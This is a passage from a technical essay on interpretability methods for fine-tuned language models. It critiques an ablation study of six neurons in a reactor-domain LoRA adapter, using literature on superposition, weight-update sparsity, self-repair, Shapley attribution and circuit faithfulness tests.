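Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. Neuron 1 contributes to all three, although a researcher who tested only questions about pumps would call it the pump neuron. Neuron 2 separates valves from turbines. Without it, the presence of either feature produces a reading of 0.25 for both, so the later layer cannot distinguish them.

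Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features. In the early layers, many neurons fired on a wide range of unrelated word sequences. No single neuron identified the phrase "social security", but a combination of them did. The statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

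Gurnee and colleagues also cite research on toy models, in which common and important features get dedicated neurons while rarer ones share neurons. Terms such as "reactor core isolation cooling" are rare in general text, so a general model probably stores them in superposition. To improve the model's use of these terms, fine-tuning would then have to adjust many neurons that also serve other purposes.

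### Neurons that respond to one language

Single neurons sometimes correspond to a feature. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the probe to one neuron, they found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to respond only to French text or only to Python code. Language is a good candidate for a dedicated neuron because it is common in the training data and helps predict nearly every token.

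Silencing each model's French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so higher loss means worse predictions. If the original losses were 3 in the smallest model and 2 in the largest, these increases would raise perplexity by about 27 percent and 0.4 percent respectively. The larger model's neuron detects French well, but silencing it barely affects how well the model predicts French text.

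The larger model may have split the job among more specific neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that some features gained dedicated neurons as models grew, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

It is also hard to show that a neuron responds to only one feature. A probe trained to separate politicians' names from other people's names may pick a neuron that responds to all political content. If it is trained to separate politicians' names from random words, it may pick one that responds to any person. A unit that became more active on reactor questions could likewise respond to engineering, technical English or questions in general. Gurnee and colleagues think current methods cannot conclusively show that a neuron represents a single feature.

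Lee's output coordinates are a less promising place to look for this kind of alignment, since the residual stream has no privileged basis.

### How many weights change

Several groups have counted how many weights differ after further training. They compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from scores or preferences. Lee's training was supervised. The counts vary enormously:

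| Measurement | What counts as changed | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*) | Difference from the base model | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*) | Different 16-bit value | 81% | 32% |
| Released models (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*) | Difference above 0.00001 | 85–94% | 4–31.5% |

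The figure of 98 percent needs some caution. Bai and colleagues compared three models with the base, two supervised and one trained by RL, and report 97.8 percent for all three, with 55.23 percent for the normalisation layers in every case. This close agreement is odd because the RL run used a learning rate fifty times smaller than the supervised runs. Something common to all the comparisons, such as the reference model or the way the weights were stored, may account for much of the count. Zhu and colleagues measured models from the same released family and found a large difference between the two kinds of training, though by their count supervised fine-tuning still changed about four fifths of the weights.

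Rounding explains much of the disagreement about RL. Most developers run models with weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which such steps accumulate.

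*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 32-bit weights with their lower-precision copies during RL training of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Each time the system updated the model that generates answers, more than 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights had changed, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of their 16-bit copies had. In an 8-bit format, the share was below 0.1 percent. The same training step can therefore appear to change nearly every weight or almost none, depending on the numerical precision. Rounding can also hide small changes when a LoRA update is added to 16-bit weights.

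A fixed threshold can also miss real changes. BF16 values near 0.001 are about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under the 0.00001 rule. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues judge changes relative to the size of the weight.

Retraining experiments, as well as counts of changed weights, support the case for sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had visibly changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its counterpart in the original model. The tiny changes elsewhere evidently weren't needed. This is good evidence that some training can succeed by altering a minority of weights, although the researchers had to complete a full run to find out which ones.

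Few changed weights can still mean many changed neurons. In Gemma 3 1B, each neuron has 1,152 input weights in each of two matrices. If training changed 0.6 percent of the weights at random, the chance that a neuron would have no changed weight in one of those matrices is

$$(1-0.006)^{1152}\approx0.001$$

About 99.9 percent of neurons would therefore have at least one altered input weight. Real changes are not random, so the actual share could be lower. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that almost all matrices in all layers had similar shares of changed weights, and that the updates reached more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. LoRA updates, by contrast, are low in rank but change nearly every entry.

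Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same base but used different data and algorithms. In one block, the sets of visibly changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 percent, against 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. Which weights change visibly therefore depends partly on the base model, whatever the subject of the training. If the same is true of supervised LoRA training, some of Lee's six units might rank among the most changed after fine-tuning on any subject.

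### Small shifts in medical models

Measurements of medical models suggest that supervised training changes weights widely but not by much. Tanwar and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.9975 to 0.9998 between the weights of three medical models and those of the models they came from. Cosine similarity compares directions, and 1 means that they are identical. If the two sets of weights have about the same overall length, the relative size of the change is

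$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}\approx\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

This gives 7 percent for the medical Llama model and 2 percent for the other two.

These similarities show that the total change was small, whether or not it was confined to a few places. Tanwar and colleagues infer from them that fine-tuning modified only a small subset of the model's representations, but adding random noise of 2 percent to every weight would also give a similarity of 0.9998.

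They also recorded which neurons were active, meaning above zero, on 100 million tokens of medical articles. The patterns before and after fine-tuning differed little in any layer, though in the Llama models the difference rose sharply in the final layers. Small changes in weights would produce this result, since most neurons would stay on the same side of zero. The comparison doesn't measure how active a neuron is, so a neuron whose activation rose from 3 to 5 would count as unchanged. Edit distance, the measure used, can also understate differences because it allows insertions and deletions. For example, 1010 and 0101 differ in all four positions, but their edit distance is 2 because deleting the first 1 from 1010 and adding a 1 at the end gives 0101.

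Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of each weight change lay along directions that the base matrix already wrote to strongly. The score was above 0.97 for the MLP matrices that hold the write vectors, but below 0.3 for the two that compute the activations. They conclude that medical training adds new directions mainly in those two matrices.

The shapes of the matrices explain part of this contrast. In Llama 3 8B, the matrices that compute activations turn 4,096 inputs into 14,336 outputs, so their outputs can span at most 4,096 independent directions. A random change to these matrices would typically score no more than about $\sqrt{4096/14336}=0.53$, while a random change to the matrix of write vectors could score close to 1. The medical models scored lower than 0.53, so fine-tuning may still have favoured new directions, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

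Together, the measurements are consistent with small shifts in most weights that leave most neurons firing on roughly the same inputs as before.

### A sparser description in another basis

A change can be spread over many neurons and still have a simple description. In the five-unit example, all five activations change, but they move together along the direction (3, 2, −2, 2, 2), so a single number describes everything the adapter did. Researchers who favour learned features or directions argue that neurons are the wrong units to count. One alternative is the sparse autoencoder latents that OpenAI used to study misalignment. Another is the average activation difference in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where one direction was enough to reveal the subject a model was trained on and to steer its text towards that subject.

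One objection is that any single change looks sparse if the researcher defines an axis along it afterwards. A direction is informative only if it also predicts the model's behaviour on new questions. Directions from narrow training may also reflect little more than overfitting to the documents' shared subject.

Learned features also have technical problems, and Arora and colleagues list several. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, leaving an uninterpretable error term that may affect the output. One concept can split across several latents. A specific latent can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a "pump" latent does not activate on "jet pump" because another latent covers that phrase. Comparing models at different stages of training requires extra computation, though there is evidence that autoencoders trained on a base model transfer well to instruction-tuned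 versions. Bai and colleagues add that the results depend on design choices, such as which layer to use and how many latents may be active.

Arora and colleagues also question whether learned features are sparser. On subject–verb agreement, circuits made of MLP neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they used the MLP's output coordinates instead of its neurons. With a standard attribution method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents, but a more accurate method closed the gap. Agreement matters in almost every sentence, so it may be the sort of feature that gets dedicated neurons, and the result may not extend to rare technical facts.

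LoRA provides its own basis, which avoids the error term. Lee's adapter acts through eight numbers in each of seven matrices in each of 26 layers, or 1,456 numbers per token. Setting them all to zero would restore the base model exactly. Many pairs of $B$ and $A$ have the same product, so the eight numbers in each matrix are not unique, but a singular value decomposition of $BA$ gives a standard set of directions ordered by size. Lee could remove these one at a time, select the most important using half of the questions and test them on the other half. None of these directions is guaranteed to correspond to a concept an engineer would recognise, but there are fewer than one hundredth as many of them as MLP neurons in the model, and together they contain everything fine-tuning changed.

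## Why silencing one unit can change little: backups, opposition and interaction

When fine-tuning spreads a change over a whole layer, each unit holds a small share of it, so silencing one unit removes little. But silencing a unit with a large share can also leave the score almost unchanged, depending on what the other units do. Lee silenced six units one at a time and then together, and took the difference between the results as evidence of a circuit. Simple arithmetic shows what this difference can and can't establish.

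### Two units in four arrangements

Suppose two units can together add 10 points to a model's score. If their effects are additive, each adds 5 points whatever the other does. If either unit is enough, the model gets all 10 points as long as one works. If both are needed, it gets none of them unless both work.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss minus sum of single losses |
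|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Both needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures interaction, which is positive when the units back each other up and negative when they depend on each other.

Silencing units only one at a time can't distinguish a pair of backups from a pair of useless units, because each single loss is zero in both cases. Single losses of 5 and 5 are ambiguous too. The joint loss would be 10 if the units' effects add, 5 if a behaviour worth 5 points needs both units, and could be 15 if the units partly back each other up.

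The table also fits poorly with Lee's description of the model's expertise as an emergent property of a circuit "operating in concert". If the model needed all six units at once, silencing any one of them would do as much harm as silencing them all, but silencing #890 or #560 alone did no harm. The results fit units whose effects add up or units that back each other up, and neither arrangement requires the units to work together.

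### Adding up the reactor scores

We can check whether the six units back each other up by comparing their joint loss with the sum of their single losses. Lee's text gives three of the single losses: 0.003 for #1066, 0.000 for #890 and −0.002 for #560 (the score rose). These add up to 0.001, and the joint loss was 0.011. If the effects add, the other three units must account for the remaining 0.010, an average of about 0.0033 each. Allowing for rounding in the published scores, that average is between 0.0023 and 0.0043.

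Lee does not give the scores for those three units (#1086, #176 and #941) in the text, but losses of that size would not be unusual. Silencing #1066 caused a loss of about the same size, #1086 was the only other unit with a significant effect on its own, and Lee describes most of the single results as slight degradations. The whole joint effect could therefore be the sum of the units' separate effects.

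If the three missing losses were 0.001 each, the single losses would add up to 0.004, and the joint loss would be nearly three times as large. That would suggest backups, if the difference were larger than chance would produce. Lee could check this without running the model again, by subtracting the six single losses from the joint loss for each question and testing whether the average result differs from zero.

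The choice of measure could still mislead. Suppose the model always writes the highest-scoring word, the right word leads its nearest rival by 1.0, and three units each add 0.4 to that lead. Silencing one unit cuts the lead to 0.6 and silencing two cuts it to 0.2, so the model still writes the right word. Silencing all three puts the rival ahead by 0.2, and the word changes. The units' effects on the lead simply add, but the units would look like backups for one another under BLEU, which depends only on the words written. The log-probability of the reference answer would avoid this problem because it also reflects changes too small to alter a word.

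The network's structure is another reason to expect the effects to add. Only normalisation and the output matrix come after Lee's six units, and matrix multiplication sums their contributions. For a given preceding text, the units' effects on each word's score must therefore add up, apart from the effect of normalisation. When the hook zeroes #890, the model has already computed the other units in the block, and no units come later. Other neurons therefore can't respond to the loss of #890, although Lee suggests that it may be redundant because they compensate.

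### Dividing a joint effect fairly

Ranking units by the loss from silencing each one alone can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose units A and B back each other up on a behaviour that adds 10 points to a score, and a third unit, C, independently adds 4. Silencing A, B or C alone lowers the score by 0, 0 or 4 points respectively, so C looks like the only important unit, although silencing all three lowers it by 14.

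The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the joint loss among the units. To calculate it, we silence the units one after another and record how much the score falls at each step. A unit's Shapley value is the average fall when it is silenced, taken over all possible orders. In half of the orders, A goes before B, and silencing A doesn't change the score. In the other half, B is already silenced, so silencing A lowers the score by 10 points. A's value is therefore 5, and so is B's, while C's is 4. The three values add up to the joint loss of 14.

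In general, let $L(S)$ be the loss from silencing a set of units $S$. For unit $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ units, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[L(S\cup\{i\})-L(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the extra loss from silencing unit $i$ when the units in $S$ are already silent, and the fraction is the share of silencing orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$.

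The method is fair in that the values always add up to the joint loss, two interchangeable units get the same value, and a unit that never makes a difference gets zero. No other method meets these three conditions and also makes a unit's value for the sum of two scores equal the sum of its values for each score.

But a fair division doesn't show how the units work together. A and B both get a value of 5 in the first three arrangements in the table, whether their effects add up, they back each other up or they depend on each other. A researcher studying the mechanism also has to report the interaction.

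The number of combinations to test doubles with each added unit. Six units have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which Lee tested eight: none silenced, each one alone, and all six. Testing the other 56 would require 56 × 261 = 14,616 short answers. The 1,152 output coordinates in the layer have about 10³⁴⁷ combinations, so researchers have to estimate the values for large sets from a sample of the orders in which units can be silenced. A hundred random orders of 60 units would require at most 6,000 silenced versions of the model.

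### When later layers make up for a loss

When a researcher silences a unit outside the last block, later units can respond and may restore part of the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because damage to one layer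 can spread to the next.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the same token. Late MLP layers, which often lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The model had not been trained to work with missing parts, because its training did not include dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units.

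Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon with single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the drop in the right token's score that a head's direct effect predicts and the actual drop. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the original effect, so the right token scored higher without the head.

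Some of this repair needs no response from later units at all. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's score $\ell$ as

$$\Delta\ell=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the intervention, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a rescaling of 2 percent hides more than half of the head's contribution.

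Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. The result depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing the output shrank the residual stream on all the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while substituting its output from other text did so on about 91 percent of them. Normalisation is the only kind of self-repair that could have affected Lee's results.

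Later MLP neurons account for another part of this self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the strongest such neuron in the last layer offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons responsible varied between prompts. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

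### Silencing as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the apparent repair comes from units that were already opposing the signal before it was removed. They tested this on true/false judgements in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly. They then measured the difference between the model's average score for the tokens giving the right verdict and its average score for those giving the wrong one.

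They first identified the core, the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict. To measure the core's share, they gave its neurons the activations they have on the opposite statement:

| Model | Core neurons | Intact margin | Margin with core swapped | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
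| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

(Each margin is the sum for a true statement and its false partner.)

These effects are very large for one or two neurons among several hundred thousand, but the swap both removes the core's signal and supplies the signal for the wrong verdict. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in activation, removing the signal alone would reduce it by about half as much, or 26 to 28 percent.

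To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on one scale, which they call the dose. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on the statement under test and $a'$ on its partner. With $m$ as the midpoint and $\Delta=a'-a$, replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values for true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has for the opposite statement.

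Zeroing a neuron can give any dose on this scale. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, zeroing gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal for the correct verdict. Zeroing would therefore harm the model's judgement of the true statement and help its judgement of the false one, and the two effects could cancel out when results are averaged across statements. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average is safer, but can still give a large dose if the neuron barely distinguishes between the two statements. In the experiments, the dose from this method reached a magnitude of 5.1.

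Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contributions of other units depended on the dose. They held the core at a chosen dose and replaced a later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core held at the same dose there. The amount by which this lowered the margin was the later unit's contribution, $E$. A positive $E$ means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

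$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the dose is zero, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. Units with a negative $\gamma$ are counterweights, which oppose the core, and units with a positive $\gamma$ are relays, which pass on its signal.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. Its contribution is −2.14 in the intact model, where it opposes the right verdict, and +1.09 when the core carries the opposite signal. A straight line between these points gives −0.52 at a dose of zero, where the core's signal is removed. By this estimate, the neuron would still oppose the right verdict, but less strongly. A researcher who only removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by about 1.6 and might wrongly conclude that it was compensating for the loss.

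Of the 81 later units and directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the typical error was about 9 percent of a unit's range. The more closely a unit's input weights matched the core's write vector, the steeper its slope tended to be, but the match did not show whether the unit would be a counterweight or a relay.

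Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation could explain these changes. In the three counterweights they examined, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30 percent for deletion, because deleting a value usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping one, as they did here, need not. They say that their figure does not carry over to deletion.

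The counterweights also respond in the models before instruction tuning, so their opposition to the core dates from the original training. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, they made up for 6 to 11 percent of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned versions and 11 to 27 percent in the earlier ones, so most of the core's effect remained visible.

The experiments with two core neurons give mixed evidence of interaction. In Mistral, changing both neurons by a small dose shifted the counterweights by more than the total from changing each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that when they change only one core neuron, the other still carries part of the signal. They describe the larger joint effect as a general result, but their figures for Gemma do not show it. A full swap of both neurons in Gemma shifted the average contribution by 0.43, less than the 0.47 total from swapping them separately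 (0.34 and 0.13).

The evidence for the law as a whole comes mainly from one kind of judgement at a single token. In a separate test on a GPT-2 task about which of two people receives something, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. Beyond a dose of −1, most units' responses flattened out. The researchers also chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere in the model.

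The results also don't rule out genuine backups, units that do nothing in the intact model and become active only after the core is silenced. Such units would not fit the law, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that they may exist. Their experiments don't show whether knowledge added by specialised fine-tuning behaves the same way. An answer about a reactor involves many word choices, and there may be no natural opposite statement to set the scale for them.

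### Reading a null result

McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect. A null result for one unit has at least five possible explanations, and different experiments can separate them:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little statistical power | A loss appears with more questions or a finer measure |
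| Redundancy | Silencing the unit costs more once its backups are silent |
| Opposition | Silencing the unit costs more while a suspected counterweight stays at its normal activation |
| Untested context | A loss appears on inputs that activate the unit strongly |
| Irrelevance | None of these tests finds more than a negligible effect |

Low power is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose the loss from silencing a unit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.025. With 261 questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.0015, and an ordinary test would detect a true loss of 0.003 only about half the time. Chance could then easily split several units with identical effects into significant "hubs" and apparently harmless units. Detecting a loss of 0.001 four times out of five would take about 4,900 questions. Lee doesn't report the variation between questions, so these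 figures are only illustrative. A confidence interval for each unit's loss would show how large an effect the test could have missed.

Testing for redundancy is harder because the researcher has to find the backup. Gemma 3 1B has about 16 billion pairs of MLP neurons, far too many to silence one pair at a time. A more practical method is to silence a set of neurons already known to matter, then remeasure the effect of every other neuron. Those whose effects have grown are candidate backups. Gradually silencing more units can also expose backups. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that deactivating more and more language neurons revealed fallback mechanisms for choosing a language.

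Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is important if the model fully compensates for its loss. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher concerned about failures could tolerate losing the component as long as its backup worked, but one tracing how the intact model reached an answer would have to include it.

To test for opposition, the researcher needs to hold the suspected opposing unit fixed while silencing the first. Freezing all later units is simpler, but it leaves only the direct effect, so it would miss a unit that works by influencing later layers. The average effect can also be zero because opposite effects on different questions cancel, which a plot of the individual losses would show.

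Some of these explanations do not apply to Lee's #890. If silencing it changed none of the 261 answers, as Lee's account suggests, the unit probably changes fewer than about 1.2 percent of answers to similar questions. Because it is in the last block, no later block could have made up for its loss or cancelled its effect. The unit may be irrelevant, it may matter only in contexts that were not tested, or silencing it may have changed the words' scores too little to alter the text. Log-probabilities would reveal these small changes.

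## Whether a list of units amounts to a circuit

Lee's six units are all in the same block, so none receives another's output directly. Because this is the model's last block, one unit can affect another only by changing a word of the answer, which then becomes input for predicting the next word. At most, the six are the endpoints of a circuit whose other parts lie in earlier layers. Lee's only evidence for calling #1066 and #1086 hubs is that silencing them lowered the score, which does not show that they have the many connections that define a hub.

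### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Arora and colleagues tested their subject–verb circuits for faithfulness and completeness. Researchers can also test a circuit for minimality. To define these three properties, let $F(S)$ be the model's score when the units in a set $S$ work normally and every other unit stays at its average activation. Let $M$ be all the units, $C$ the proposed circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty set.

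- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone matches the whole model: $F(C)\approx F(M)$.
- **Completeness.** Without the circuit, nothing useful is left: $F(M\setminus C)\approx F(\varnothing)$. A stricter version removes the same units from both the circuit and the model and requires $F(C\setminus K)\approx F(M\setminus K)$ for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- **Minimality.** Every unit in the circuit should matter in at least one setting. For each unit $i$ there should be some $K$, made up of other units in $C$, for which $F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus(K\cup\{i\}))$ is clearly above zero.

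Backups show why one test is not enough. Suppose units A and B can each supply a behaviour worth 10 points without the other, and unit D does nothing:

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, because B still supplies 10 points | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No, because D never matters |

The pair is minimal because removing B costs 10 points once A has gone.

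Faithfulness also depends on where the scale starts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, define it as

$$\left(1-\frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}\right)\times100\%$$

Suppose guessing scores 50 on a test, a useless circuit scores the same, and the full model scores 80. The formula gives the circuit a faithfulness of 62.5 percent. Its faithfulness is 0 when measured from $F(\varnothing)=50$ instead of from zero.

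### The tests applied to six units in one layer

Lee could have run a version of each test, but only the silencing of all six units comes close to one.

| Requirement | Test for the six units | What Lee did |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Trace which earlier units drive each one and which words it promotes | Nothing |
| Function | Predict each unit's effect on new questions, then check | Read individual answers |
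| Faithfulness | Insert the six adapted values in the base model | Nothing |
| Completeness | Restore the six base values in the adapted model | Zeroed all six |
| Minimality | Silence each unit with every combination of the others silent | Silenced each unit with the others working |

A literal test of faithfulness would hold every other unit in the model at its average, which would be pointless here because the six units would receive no information about the question beyond the latest word. Inserting their values from the adapted model into the base model is a fairer test, because it tests only whether they carry what fine-tuning added. Even a good result would leave most of the circuit unexplained, since the adapted model's earlier layers would have computed the inserted values.

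The list of six neurons is far from complete. Removing a complete set should remove nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning, but zeroing these six removed about 9 percent. Restoring their base-model values instead might give a different figure, but the loss would have to be about eleven times as large for the list to be complete.

As for minimality, Lee tested each unit only with the other five all working, which is one of the 32 possible combinations of those five working or silenced. Unit #890 had no observable effect in that test, so it isn't clear that it belongs in the circuit unless it matters in one of the other 31 combinations.

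### A ranking of units cannot show a changed connection

The strength of the direct connection from an earlier neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is $k_j\cdot v_i$, the dot product of $j$'s input weights and $i$'s output weights. Normalisation rescales this product, and a gated neuron has two such products because it has two sets of input weights. Fine-tuning can change the product without changing either neuron's average activation.

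Suppose one neuron detects pumps, another detects valves, and a later neuron J reads both. Before fine-tuning, J's connection to the pump neuron is 1 and its connection to the valve neuron is 0. Fine-tuning swaps them. Half of the test questions concern pumps and half concern valves:

| Neuron | Pump questions | Valve questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump detector, before and after | 2 | 0 | 1 |
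| Valve detector, before and after | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| J before fine-tuning | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| J after fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 1 |

J now does the opposite of what it did before, but every average is unchanged, so a ranking by average change would give all three neurons a score of zero. A ranking by root mean square change would identify J, whose activation changes by 2 on every question, but it would not show which of J's inputs had changed.

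A useful measure of altered connections has to weight each one by its effect on the output. Two neighbouring MLP blocks in Gemma 3 1B have 6,912² (about 48 million) direct connections between their neurons, and a low-rank update probably changes nearly all of them slightly. Counting the altered connections would therefore not show which ones matter.

### What circuit studies of fine-tuning have found

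Early circuit studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model already has. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of the entities in a text and concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. In the same period, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a thin wrapper over abilities that the model retained. Wang, Hu and colleagues object that such studies often used tasks the original model already did well on. GPT-2, for example, scores about 98 percent on a common test of identifying which of two people receives something.

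The researchers therefore chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their base models did badly. LoRA training at rank 8 raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy at continuing number sequences from 15.7 to 79.6 percent. Throughout training, the researchers searched for circuits using questions kept out of the training data. They scored each connection by attribution, using integrated gradients between a normal prompt and an altered one, and kept the top 5 percent.

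Between consecutive checkpoints, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as much as its nodes, relative to the number of each in the original circuit. The same was true under full fine-tuning and in two larger models. Connections appeared and disappeared mostly in the middle layers and changed least in the early ones, though circuits for tasks other than addition and subtraction relied more on later layers. Lee searched only the final block, so would have missed most changes of this kind.

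Connections will tend to change more than nodes, partly because a node can stay in a circuit while most of its connections are replaced. Some connections would also cross the 5 percent cutoff by chance. Repeating the search on one unchanged model with new questions would show how much of the change is due to chance. Subtracting that amount from the change between checkpoints would give a better estimate of the effect of training.

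The base model's circuits were also faithful, scoring above 77 percent by the formula given earlier, even though the model got most of the problems wrong. A faithful circuit reproduces what a model does, including its mistakes, so finding one in the reactor study's adapted model would not show that the model contained any knowledge about reactors.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also used the connections to guide training, giving the five layers whose connections had changed most a LoRA rank of 32 and the others a rank of 8. Average accuracy across the five kinds of problem was about 4 points higher than when five random layers had the larger rank. The gain was 10.5 points on number sequences but only 0.5 on multiplication and division. This suggests that changed connections can help identify layers worth training. However, the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain, because on most tasks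 the researchers also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers, and they don't report the rates used with the random layers.

Other researchers have also found that fine-tuning does more than strengthen existing parts. Chen, Zhu and Wang cite studies in which it changed circuits' strength, wiring and key nodes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives another reason to study wiring. In a May 2026 note in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of its early results, it reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with that feature will change a model's behaviour.

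### Whether careful searches find one circuit per task

A circuit can pass a silencing test and still be a poor description of how a model does a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* proposes that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning most of its units recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

The researchers tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion weights. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives something, copying a colour from the prompt, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution. A task's circuit was the set of units kept in at least half of its examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200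 other questions from its own task and from the other five.

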